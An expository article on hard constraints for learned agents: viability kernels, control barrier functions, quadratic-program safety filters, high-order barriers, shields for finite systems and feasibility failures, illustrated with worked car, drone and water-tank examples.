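# Control barrier functions and infinite-cost regions as hard constraints on learned agents

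## Hard constraints, safe sets and states from which failure is unavoidable

A learned agent is a program that gets its behaviour from data or trial and error rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Examples include a robot that learned to walk in simulation and a language model. Much of this training uses rewards, which are numbers the agent receives for what it does, and adjusts the agent to make their total high. A hard constraint rules out certain situations or acts, however much reward they would bring. A designer can write one as a control barrier function, which limits what the agent may do at each moment, or as a region of infinite cost, which the agent's own optimisation should avoid.

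### Vetoes and prices

A similar distinction exists in law. *Prices and Sanctions?*, a teaching page from Living Economics, contrasts two kinds of fine that are easy to confuse because both involve a payment. Many drivers treat a parking fine as the price of a convenience and pay it when the spot is worth the money. A fine for drunk driving is a sanction, because it punishes something that nobody should do at all.

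An agent that maximises its total score may choose a plan that includes a crash if the crash loses it 100 points and arriving early gains it 150. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points does not rule this out, because a larger bonus can still outweigh it. The same is true of any finite penalty, since the agent compares plans only by their total scores. A hard constraint excludes the crash however large the reward.

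The term is also used for language models. Anthropic has a list of "hard constraints" on the behaviour of its Claude models, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. It argues that these constraints make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but concedes that a model can apply them badly in unforeseen situations. The constraints are written in prose, and training has to turn them into behaviour. In control theory, a constraint is a set of states or an inequality, so it is possible to prove things about it.

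### A car approaching a wall

For a car driving towards a wall, the *state* is the distance to the wall together with the car's speed. The *action* is how hard the car brakes or accelerates at a given moment. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action from the state, and in a learned agent it is often a neural network. The *dynamics* are the laws of motion, which determine the next state from the current state and action. The *reward* might be one point per metre covered. An agent adds up its future rewards, usually after multiplying each one by a *discount factor*, a number just below one, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a point that arrives in 100 steps counts for about 0.37 now, and any penalty for a crash 100 steps away shrinks in the same proportion.

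The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, which here are all the states in which the car has hit the wall. The designer wants to keep the car in a *safe set*, a set of states that includes none from the failure set.

Forbidding only the failure set is not enough to prevent failure. Suppose a car's brakes can reduce its speed by at most 8 metres per second each second. At speed v, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and about 56 metres at 30. If it is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second, it has not yet broken a rule that forbids only crashes, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Full braking would only reduce the impact speed to about 15.5 metres per second. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a policy that only has to stay out of the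 failure set at each step may reach a state where it can no longer do so.

Such a state is *doomed*, or "unviable" in much of the literature. The *viability kernel* is the set of states that are neither failed nor doomed, which are those from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the car, these are the states with a gap of at least v²/16. Membership depends on whether such a policy exists, not on whether the agent follows it, so a car 60 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second is in the kernel even if its driver is asleep.

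Massiani and colleagues call the kernel the largest safe set, because any trajectory that leaves it fails within finite time. Engineers often prefer a smaller safe set for the margin it gives, but not every subset of the kernel is a safe set. For example, the states in which the car still has room to stop and is moving at 20 metres per second or more all lie in the kernel, but no policy can keep the car among them, because it eventually has to brake below 20.

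The kernel comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s on. His *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982) contrasts it with optimal control. Optimal control assigns a cost to every trajectory and picks the one with the lowest cost, which requires a decision-maker who knows enough about the future to calculate the costs. Viability theory keeps the trajectories that obey the constraints at every instant and discards the others. According to Aubin, any control will do inside the permitted region. At the boundary, the direction of motion matters: if it points outward, the system is in a crisis and must find another control or enlarge the region, or the trajectory ends. A car about to touch the wall has no control left that would prevent the collision, so it has to change control 25 metres earlier, at the edge of the kernel,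 where braking still works.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), requires that the agent can avoid failure "almost surely", which means with probability one. This keeps the constraint strict, but if the dynamics are random, there may be states from which every policy has a one per cent risk of failure. The definition excludes these states from the kernel, even though failure from them is far from certain.

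### Forward invariance and Nagumo's condition

A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves it. Designers want safe sets to have this property, but they cannot check it by following every possible trajectory forever. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo found a local test, which requires that the motion not point outward anywhere on the boundary of the set. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides an English version of his German paper.

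Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the modern formula. Describe the set by a smooth function h of the state x that is zero or more inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, and write ḣ for the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The set is forward invariant exactly when

ḣ(x) ≥ 0 at every state x where h(x) = 0.

Only the boundary counts, because a continuous path cannot get out without crossing it.

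The formula requires h to have a non-zero slope on the boundary, as Ames and colleagues note. For example, h = −x³ describes the set of numbers up to zero. If a point moves steadily to the right, the rate of change of h is zero at x = 0, so the point passes the test but still leaves the set.

If the velocity merely varies continuously with the state, Nagumo's condition ensures only that at least one solution of the equations stays in the set. To ensure that every solution stays, he added a requirement that the formula omits. The velocity just outside the set may differ from the velocity at the nearest point inside by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. For example, take the motion ẋ = 2√|x| and let the set again be the numbers up to zero. The velocity at zero is zero, so a point that starts there can stay there forever. But x = t² solves the same equation from the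 same start and leaves the set at once.

The car passes the test when h is based on the kernel and fails it when h is the gap alone. First let h be the gap minus v²/16, so that h = 0 marks the edge of the kernel. With acceleration a, the rate of change is ḣ = −v − va/8. Full braking (a = −8) gives exactly zero, which is allowed, and anything gentler gives a negative number, so a moving car at the edge of the kernel has only one permissible action. Now let h be the gap alone, which corresponds to forbidding only the crash. Then ḣ = −v, which doesn't depend on the acceleration, so a moving car at the wall violates the condition however hard it brakes.

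In Nagumo's equations, the state alone determines the motion. Ames and colleagues recount that viability theory extended the question to controlled systems, where it became whether some available action keeps the motion from pointing out of the set. A control barrier function also limits how fast h may fall everywhere in the set, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

### Three layers of states

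Each state in such a problem is thus viable, doomed or failed. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) illustrated this in *A Learnable Safety Measure* with a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground, where gravity gets stronger further down. At each step the ship can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. It has five states. In states 1 to 3 it can avoid a crash forever, in state 4 it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing, and state 5 is the crash. In state 3 only one action saves the ship, and it can never get back to states 1 and 2. The paper measures the safety of each state by the number of actions that keep the ship viable.

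Failure can also become unavoidable well before it happens. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, studied a standard model of running, a point mass of 80 kilograms on a springy leg one metre long. The state is the height at the top of each hop, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands, between 0 and 30 degrees. They simulated a fine grid of heights and angles and put the lower edge of the kernel at 0.675. Below it, the model may make several more hops, each lower than the last, but it then falls, and an observer who watches only for falls would notice nothing wrong until that point.

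| System | Viable | Doomed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 20 m/s, braking at up to 8 m/s² | gap of 25 m or more | gap under 25 m, no impact yet | has hit the wall |
| Spaceship of Heim and colleagues | states 1, 2, 3 | state 4 | state 5 |
| Hopping model of Heim and Spröwitz | height 0.675 to 1 | height above 0 and below 0.675 | body on the ground |

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a trimming procedure for finding the layers in a small system. The procedure starts with every state-action pair that does not fail immediately, then removes each pair that leads to a state with no pairs left. This may leave more states without pairs, so the removal step repeats until nothing changes. The states that still have pairs form the kernel.

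### Ways to write the veto

One way to enforce a hard constraint is to remove, at each step, the actions that would take the state out of the safe set. For the car, this means removing everything short of full braking once it reaches the edge of the kernel, the set of states from which it can still avoid failure. The removed actions are unavailable whatever their reward, so a larger reward can't lead the agent to choose them. But the designer has to know a workable safe set beforehand. If the designer removes only the actions that lead directly to failed states, the car can still enter states from which failure is unavoidable.

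Another way is to make failure infinitely costly and let the agent optimise. The set of failure states is sometimes called an "infinite-cost stratum", meaning a layer of states with infinite cost, though the term is not standard in control theory. Every path from a state where failure is unavoidable also has infinite total cost, because a discounted infinite cost is still infinite. An exact optimiser therefore avoids these doomed states too, without anyone having to specify which they are. This is an advantage over forbidding crashes one step at a time. However, once the agent is in a doomed state, all actions have the same infinite cost, so the objective gives it no reason to brake, even though a crash at 15 metres per second is better than one at 20. The argument also assumes an exact optimiser, but a trained neural network does not optimise exactly.

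Reinforcement learning practitioners commonly assign a large finite penalty to failure. Formally, this lets an agent accept failure in exchange for enough reward. Massiani and colleagues prove that the penalty can still act as a hard constraint if it exceeds a certain threshold and if the time from entering a state where failure is unavoidable to the failure itself has an upper limit.

Barrier functions and infinite costs are closely related. Ames and colleagues trace the word "barrier" to optimisation, where mathematicians add a barrier function to a cost to keep the search out of unwanted regions. The earliest control barrier function in their current line of work went to infinity at the boundary of the safe set.

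### What theorems, computations and experiments can show

A theorem about a safe set covers every trajectory, including untested ones, but only where its assumptions hold. Suppose rain halves the car's braking to 4 metres per second each second. Stopping from 20 metres per second now takes 50 metres, so a car 30 metres from the wall cannot avoid hitting it. The dry-road calculation still places that car in the kernel, because the calculation is mathematically correct but assumes stronger braking than the car now has. Heim and colleagues, citing earlier work with quadcopters, remark that safety guarantees are only as good as the models behind them.

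Most algorithms for computing safe sets divide the state space into a grid, which introduces error. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) reports that, under technical assumptions and for a slightly altered version of the dynamics, the computed kernel lies inside the true one, so any error would exclude safe states rather than include unsafe ones. The altered dynamics match the original only as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. For discrete-time systems, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) reports that standard methods on a finite grid may classify unsafe states as safe.

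An experiment can estimate a success or failure rate without a model of the dynamics. When Heim and Spröwitz trained their hopping model from 50 random starting policies, 60 per cent more trials succeeded if the early training also began from states from which failure was unavoidable. This is evidence of how often training works in this model, but it doesn't establish whether any particular policy will fall. A record without failures doesn't establish this either, because a policy that fails on average once in 1,000 independent runs has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without failing. More runs without a failure lower the failure rate that is compatible with the record, but never to zero, and only for conditions like those of the test.

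## Barrier functions: the invariance theorem and the filter built on it

A controller that relied on Nagumo's boundary test alone would leave the agent unrestricted until it reached the boundary, then change its action abruptly. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) describe an older method that works this way, called invariance control, and note that its action may switch rapidly back and forth. A control barrier function also limits the agent's actions inside the safe set, so braking can start early and build up gradually.

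### From certificates to control

In the 2000s, Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced *barrier certificates*, which verify that a system with a fixed controller is safe. An engineer specifies the states in which the system may start and the states it must not reach, then looks for a function B that is zero or less on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. If B never rises as the system moves, no trajectory can get from a starting state to an unsafe one, so the engineer doesn't have to check infinitely many trajectories. However, a certificate doesn't help choose the controller's actions.

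Wieland and Allgöwer gave the first definition of a control barrier function in 2007. In the notation of the 2019 review by Ames and colleagues, their condition requires that in every state some action keeps h from falling (ḣ ≥ 0). This condition is safe but much stricter than necessary. If h is the gap minus the stopping distance, the car from the previous section would have to brake fully whenever it was moving, even a kilometre from the wall.

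The definition now in use lets h fall but limits how fast. Viability theory already contained a special case, ḣ ≥ −h, according to the review. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced the general idea in 2014, in a form that goes to infinity at the boundary. The 2016 paper calls this a *reciprocal* barrier function. The simplest example is B = 1/h, with the condition

Ḃ ≤ γ/B,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary B is small, so it may grow quickly. Near the boundary B is huge and may hardly grow at all. Integrating the inequality gives h(t) ≥ 1/√(2γt + 1/h(0)²), which is positive at every finite time, so the system never reaches the boundary. Although B goes to infinity, it is not an infinite cost in the sense of the previous section. Nobody adds B to the agent's rewards, and the controller uses it only to decide which actions to allow.

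The usual form today uses h itself, which goes to zero at the boundary, so Ames, Xu and colleagues call it a *zeroing* barrier function. Unlike the reciprocal form, it avoids the very large numbers that cause problems in software running on a vehicle, and it stays defined if noise pushes the system out of the safe set. In their cruise-control simulations it also gave a smoother braking force, although they describe their experience as limited.

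### The condition and the theorem

The theory covers systems with dynamics of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, u is the action, f(x) is how the state would move if u were zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of action. For the car, x consists of the gap d and the speed v, and u is the acceleration. The gap shrinks at the rate v whatever the driver does at that moment, and the speed changes at the rate u. Thus f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1).

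By the chain rule, the rate of change of h also splits into a part that the action does not affect and a part that is proportional to it:

ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u.

Here L_f h is the slope of h multiplied by f, and L_g h is the slope of h multiplied by g. The function h is a control barrier function if in every state, inside the safe set and in some region around it, at least one available action satisfies

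L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The function α must be strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is to multiply h by a positive constant, also written α, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −αh. If α is 1 per second and h is 5 metres, h may fall by at most 5 metres per second. At 1 metre, it may fall by at most 1 metre per second. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again.

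The central theorem assumes that h is a control barrier function and that its slope is not zero anywhere on the boundary of the safe set. Any Lipschitz continuous policy that always picks an action satisfying the inequality then makes the safe set forward invariant. Lipschitz continuity means that a small change in the state changes the action by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and it ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution from each starting state. The theorem requires nothing else of the policy, which may be a textbook controller or a neural network trained on any reward.

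For a constant α the proof takes a few lines. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt [h·e^(αt)] = (ḣ + αh)·e^(αt) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds because the policy's actions keep ḣ + αh from going negative. So h·e^(αt) never decreases, and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt).

The right-hand side decays exponentially towards zero but never becomes negative. Since h cannot fall faster than this, it cannot become negative either. With h(0) = 5 metres and α = 1 per second, at least 1.84 metres remain after one second and at least 0.25 metres after three. For a general α, Ames, Xu and colleagues instead note that the condition reduces to ḣ ≥ 0 on the boundary and apply Nagumo's theorem, which is why their theorem needs the non-zero slope.

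Outside the safe set h is negative, so −αh is positive and the inequality forces h to rise. A system pushed out by noise or a modelling error therefore moves back towards the set. The 2019 review presents this as a practical benefit of the method, but it requires an action that can raise h outside the set. The car has no such action, because full braking only holds h constant. Once the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, the formula can't prevent a collision.

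If any continuous policy keeps a closed and bounded set forward invariant, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some choice of α, so the inequality does not rule out closed and bounded sets that another method could keep safe. The proof constructs α by taking, for each margin r, the fastest fall of h anywhere in the set where h is at most r. In an unbounded set there may be no fastest fall. Ames, Xu and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which h rises at exactly 1 everywhere on the boundary, so the set is forward invariant. Just inside the boundary, however, the speed at which h falls grows without limit as one goes further out, so no α can satisfy the condition there.

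### The car and the choice of α

Suppose now that a car with weaker brakes, which can slow it by at most a = 5 metres per second each second, is d = 15 metres from a wall and is moving towards it at v = 10 metres per second. It needs v²/(2a) = 10 metres to stop, so

h = d − v²/(2a) = 15 − 10 = 5 metres.

This is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is ḣ = −v − vu/a, and the barrier condition reads −v − vu/a ≥ −αh. Solving for the acceleration gives

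u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second, the limit is 5 × (5/10 − 1) = −2.5 m/s². If the policy outputs an acceleration of +1 m/s², the filter replaces it with −2.5 m/s². The limit is never below −a while h ≥ 0, so the brakes can always satisfy the condition. This makes h a valid control barrier function on the safe set even though braking power is limited.

The constant α determines how early the restriction takes effect. The table's second column gives the limit for the car in the state just described, and the third gives the gap below which a car at 10 metres per second may no longer accelerate at +1.

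| α (per second) | Highest allowed acceleration at a gap of 15 m (m/s²) | Gap below which a request for +1 is refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.75 | 34 m |
| 1 | −2.5 | 22 m |
| 2 | 0 | 16 m |
| 4 | +5 | 13 m |

The theorem guarantees safety for all four settings, since each requires full braking when h reaches zero. As α approaches zero, the rule turns into the condition of Wieland and Allgöwer, and the car must brake fully at any distance. A very large α does not restrict the policy until the last moment. This gives the agent more freedom but makes errors in the estimated speed or braking power more serious, because hardly any margin remains when braking starts.

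If the policy keeps outputting +1 and α is 1, the filter applies exactly the limit at each moment. After one second the car is about 6.5 metres from the wall and moving at 6.8 metres per second. The braking rises from 2.5 to a peak of about 3.9 and then eases off, and the car approaches the wall ever more slowly without touching it. Subtracting 2 from h would make the car stop two metres short instead.

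### The filter as a quadratic program

The theorem describes which actions are allowed, and it leaves open which of them to take. A safety filter takes the allowed action closest to the one that the policy asked for. Write u_π for the policy's request. The filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_π‖² over u, subject to L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh.

At each moment the state is known, so L_f h, L_g h and h are fixed numbers or vectors, and the constraint is linear in u. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues report that controllers written as quadratic programs have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

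With one constraint and no limits on the action, no solver is necessary. Geometrically, the allowed actions form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the request lies on the allowed side, the filter passes it on. Otherwise the nearest allowed action lies straight across, on the boundary itself, and to reach it the filter has to move the request in the direction of L_g h. Let s be the amount by which the request misses the condition:

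s = −(L_f h + L_g h·u_π + αh).

Moving the request by a multiple λ of L_g h raises the left-hand side of the constraint by λ‖L_g h‖², so λ must equal s/‖L_g h‖². The filtered action is therefore

u = u_π + max(0, s)·(L_g h)ᵀ/‖L_g h‖².

For the car, L_f h = −10 and L_g h = −v/a = −2. A request for +1 gives s = −(−10 − 2 + 5) = 7, and the filtered action is 1 + 7 × (−2)/4 = −2.5, as before.

The filter needs the current state, the request, f, g and h, but not the policy's weights or training data, so an engineer can retrain the network without redoing the safety argument. The filtered policy as a whole must still be Lipschitz continuous for the theorem to apply. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the solution of the quadratic program is Lipschitz continuous. The proof by Ames, Xu and colleagues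 requires, among other conditions, that the action affect the barrier function everywhere inside the safe set. They also note that adding limits on the action, such as maximum braking, removes the assurance of continuity.

A quadratic program can combine the hard constraint with a softer goal. Ames, Xu and colleagues did this for adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a chosen speed but slows down behind a slower one. The program had to keep the car at least 1.8 seconds of travel behind the one ahead, but it could deviate from the chosen speed by incurring a penalty. In a simulation, the controlled car started at 18 metres per second, 150 metres behind a car travelling at 10, with a chosen speed of 22. It reached 22 when the distance constraint allowed and otherwise settled at the speed of the car in front, always keeping the required distance.

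Their first version ignored the comfort limit on braking, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and braked harder than that. They then replaced h with a function that includes the distance needed to brake within that limit. The car braked earlier and met both requirements. Their barrier for keeping a car in its lane has the same structure as h for the car and the wall: the distance to the edge of the permitted strip minus ẏ²/(2a_max), where ẏ is the sideways speed and a_max is the largest sideways acceleration allowed.

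Safety in this sense doesn't require the system to reach its goal. A car that creeps towards a wall forever without reaching it satisfies the theorem. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes a related side effect, in which the combined program creates unwanted resting points that the system returns to after a small disturbance.

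### When the action does not affect ḣ

The gap itself, h = d, would be simpler but does not work as the barrier function because, as the previous section showed, ḣ = −v leaves out the acceleration. The barrier condition becomes v ≤ αd, and the car's action at a given moment cannot affect whether it holds at that moment. The set of allowed actions is therefore, as Ames, Xu and colleagues put it, either everything or nothing. With α = 1, a car 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second meets the condition, so the filter allows any request, including full throttle. A moment later the car may be 9 metres away at 12 metres per second, where it fails the condition and no action can immediately change that.

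The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears. The gap has relative degree two, because acceleration changes the speed and only the speed changes the gap. The problem is common, since most safety rules for robots concern positions while motors produce forces. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) illustrates it with a car that must keep a fixed distance from the car ahead.

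Early solutions handled a relative degree of two. In 2016 Nguyen and Sreenath introduced *exponential* control barrier functions, which work for any relative degree, and Xiao and Belta generalised them to *high-order* control barrier functions. The construction applies the barrier condition repeatedly. For the gap it starts with

ψ₀ = d,
ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + α₁ψ₀ = α₁d − v,
ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + α₂ψ₁ = −u − α₁v + α₂(α₁d − v).

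The acceleration appears in ψ₂, and the filter enforces ψ₂ ≥ 0, which means

u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

The proof starts from ψ₂ ≥ 0, which is the same as ψ̇₁ ≥ −α₂ψ₁. By the exponential argument, ψ₁ then stays at or above zero if it starts there. Since ψ₁ ≥ 0 is the same as ψ̇₀ ≥ −α₁ψ₀, the same argument shows that the gap d doesn't become negative. The filter therefore makes the set of states where ψ₀ and ψ₁ are both at least zero forward invariant. The car has to start in this set, which is smaller than the set of all states with a positive gap.

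That starting condition restricts the choice of α₁. When the car is 15 metres from the wall and approaching at 10 metres per second, ψ₁ is at least zero only if α₁ is at least 10/15, or about 0.67 per second. A designer can usually pick a large enough α₁, but Xiao and Belta point out that this isn't always possible. No α₁ is large enough if the car is already touching the wall and still moving towards it.

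With α₁ = α₂ = 1, the limit on the acceleration is 15 − 20 = −5, so the high-order filter requires full braking where the filter based on stopping distance required only 2.5. The brakes suffice here because the required braking then eases, falling to about 3.7 after a second. But a car travelling at 18 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres also passes the starting test, and its limit is −16, over three times what the brakes can do. Unlike the stopping-distance barrier, the formula for ψ₂ does not account for braking power.

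Nguyen and Sreenath's method is the case in which each α is a constant, which engineers can choose with standard tools from linear control theory. Xiao and Belta allow other increasing functions, such as squares and square roots, and found in cruise-control simulations that the results depended heavily on the choice of function. Designers typically choose linear functions, according to *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025).

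The 2019 review applies exponential barriers to DURUS, a two-legged robot walking across stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres means a fall. The requirement that the foot land on a stone applies only at the end of a step, but a barrier has to hold at every moment. The review therefore uses two circles and keeps the swinging foot inside one and outside the other throughout the step, so that it can only land on the stone. Each circle gives one barrier function of relative degree two. In simulation, both functions stayed at or above zero over stones at varying distances.

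A constraint that seems to need only one barrier function can also require two. Suppose a point moving along a line must stay between −1 and 1, and the action is its acceleration. The function h(y) = 1 − y² is positive between the limits and zero at both. Its slope is zero at its peak, y = 0, so the action drops out of the second derivative there as well. If the point passes through the middle fast enough, no action can satisfy the high-order condition there. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) rules this out with the usual assumption that h has the same relative degree throughout the relevant set, so that the action never loses its effect. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which no single function can both keep a system's output within the desired margin and satisfy the high-order definition.

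### Barriers for agents that act in steps

A learned policy usually runs on a computer that picks an action, holds it for a fraction of a second and then picks the next. Such an agent has dynamics of the form x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t), where t counts the steps. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, use a condition that amounts to

h(x_(t+1)) ≥ β·h(x_t), with β between 0 and 1.

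They write it with the opposite sign, so that safe states have a value of zero or less. In each safe state, some action must satisfy the inequality. After t steps, h is then at least β^t·h(x_0), which is the counterpart of the exponential bound. The proof is simpler than in continuous time and needs neither a Lipschitz continuous policy nor a non-zero slope, because each step takes a safe state to a safe state. The bound holds only at the steps, so the system might briefly leave the safe set between them.

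A β close to 1 makes the filter act early, like a small α. For steps of 0.1 seconds, β = e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, matches α = 1. The car at 15 metres and 10 metres per second must then end the step with a margin of at least 4.52 metres, down from 5. If its acceleration is constant during the step, the limit on that acceleration is about −2.59, slightly stricter than the −2.5 in continuous time.

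The drawback is that the filter is harder to compute. In continuous time the action always enters the constraint linearly, but in discrete time it passes through f and then h, either of which may be nonlinear. Even for the car, the margin after one step contains a term in u². He and colleagues note that for nonlinear systems the filter usually has to solve a non-convex problem, so a solver can get stuck at an action that is only locally optimal. They propose a function Q(x, u) of the state and action, with Q ≤ 0 for allowed actions, and choose its form to make the problem convex again.

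### Shields for finite state spaces

Some safety rules apply to discrete states, such as squares on a grid, or concern timing, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". These rules don't take the form of a smooth function on a continuous space. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) handles them with a *shield*, which blocks unsafe actions during and after training. Designers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".

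Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The agent is meant to save energy but doesn't know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

The first step is to translate the rules into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks what the rules depend on, in this case how long ago the valve switched. Because the state includes this time, a rule about timing becomes a set of forbidden states. A second automaton describes roughly how the water level can change. Combining the two gives a game with 602 states, in which the agent picks the valve setting and an opponent picks any inflow and outflow within the stated ranges.

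An algorithm then computes all states from which the agent can avoid breaking the rules forever, whatever the opponent does. This *winning region* corresponds to the viability kernel, but with a worst-case environment in place of known dynamics. The shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent in this region. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and up to 6 litres might flow in while nothing flowed out. A rule that only compared the current level with 100 would allow the valve to open at 97 and would then have no permissible way to prevent an overflow.

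Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules as long as the real environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would leave no policy able to rule out a later violation. The real environment may be less dangerous, in which case the shield is stricter than it would need to be with better information.

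A designer can place the shield before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. Replacing an unsafe choice resembles what the quadratic program does, but a finite list of actions has no built-in distance for finding the nearest safe one. The shield can instead substitute any fixed safe action, or the agent can rank its actions and the shield can take the first safe one.

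When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent can receive either a punishment for the action it chose or the reward for the action the shield carried out. With the second option, the agent has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even with punishments, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

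They tested shields in small simulations. In one, an agent learned to steer a car around a block and received a penalty for each crash. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the run. In a nine-by-nine grid with bombs and walls, the shielded agent and an unshielded agent with ordinary penalties both reached the highest reward, but an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. Computing each shield for the grids and the car took two seconds or less. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields that give guarantees about the probability of staying safe instead of ruling out every violation.

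The shield needs a model of when each action is dangerous, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside of their method and consider unavoidable. It also needs access to the state. In their experiment with the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. The agent learned from screen images, but the shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator.

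## Where the assumptions of the barrier theorem fail

The barrier theorem assumes a controller that always has an allowed action, knows the dynamics and the state exactly, and can change its action at any instant. No real machine meets all of these conditions. There are now good methods for handling bounded errors in the model, the measurements or the timing, and most of them make the agent more cautious near the boundary. Conflicts between several constraints are harder to rule out in advance, and the guarantee fails under unbounded noise for any agent with limited actuators. Even an agent that meets the theorem's conditions can get stuck.

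### No allowed action

If no available action meets the barrier condition, the filter's quadratic program has no solution. A single barrier function can cause this if it doesn't account for actuator limits, as with the high-order barrier in the previous section. Several barrier functions can also conflict even when the agent could satisfy each one alone.

Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a drone that must stay within 500 metres of two fixed stations 200 metres apart. The drone is about 450 metres from both and is flying away from them at 20.45 m/s. It can accelerate by up to 2 m/s² along each of two axes. Using both axes fully, it can accelerate towards one station at about 2.4 m/s², but the sideways part of that acceleration takes it away from the other station, so it can accelerate towards both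 at once at only about 1.95 m/s². The ordinary filter lets the drone speed up outwards because the barrier conditions for both stations still hold easily. Half a second later, the drone could still meet either condition alone, but no action meets both.

Each condition has the form c·u ≥ β, where u is the action and c and β depend on the state. Yang and He define the *joint-feasibility margin* as

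γ = max over u of the smallest value of (c·u − β) among all the conditions.

If γ is negative, no available action meets every condition. In the example, γ falls from 12 m/s² to −0.19 m/s² in one half-second step. Their repair predicts γ one step ahead for each of nine actions, ranging from the ordinary filter's choice to the action with the largest margin now. It then takes the action closest to the filter's choice that keeps the predicted γ above a threshold. If none does, it takes the action with the largest predicted γ.

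In another simulation, four drones attempted a demanding task from 20 starting conditions. The ordinary filter ran out of allowed actions in all 20 runs. The modified filter completed every run, first intervening one to two seconds before the ordinary filter failed. This is good evidence that the modified filter works on that task, but looking one step ahead does not prove that an allowed action will exist later.

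Proofs that cover a whole region exist for narrower classes of problem. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, check the corners of a region and extend the result to everything between them, if the conditions vary with the state in certain simple ways. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives explicit tests for linear systems. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that upper and lower limits on several outputs never conflict if the agent can influence each output independently, but it places no limit on the size of the action.

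### Slack variables and backup policies

Engineers often keep the quadratic program solvable by adding a *slack variable* δ, which measures how far the action may fall short of the condition:

minimise ½‖u − u_π‖² + ½pδ², subject to L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh − δ.

With slack, a solution always exists, but the constraint becomes a penalty with weight p. The car from the previous section is 15 metres from the wall and travelling at 10 metres per second, and its policy requests an acceleration of +1 m/s². The hard filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². With p = 1, the filter with slack brakes at only 1.8 m/s², although the brakes could have met the condition in full. With p = 100 it brakes at 2.49 m/s², and no finite p gives exactly 2.5 m/s².

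Penalizing δ instead of δ² helps, because any penalty weight above 1.75 then restores the full 2.5 in this state. But the necessary weight rises with the distance between the request and the allowed actions, so an extreme enough request can make any fixed weight insufficient. The cruise controller in the previous section put the slack on its speed goal and kept the barrier hard. This stops the goal from overriding the barrier, but it doesn't help if the brakes are too weak to satisfy the barrier.

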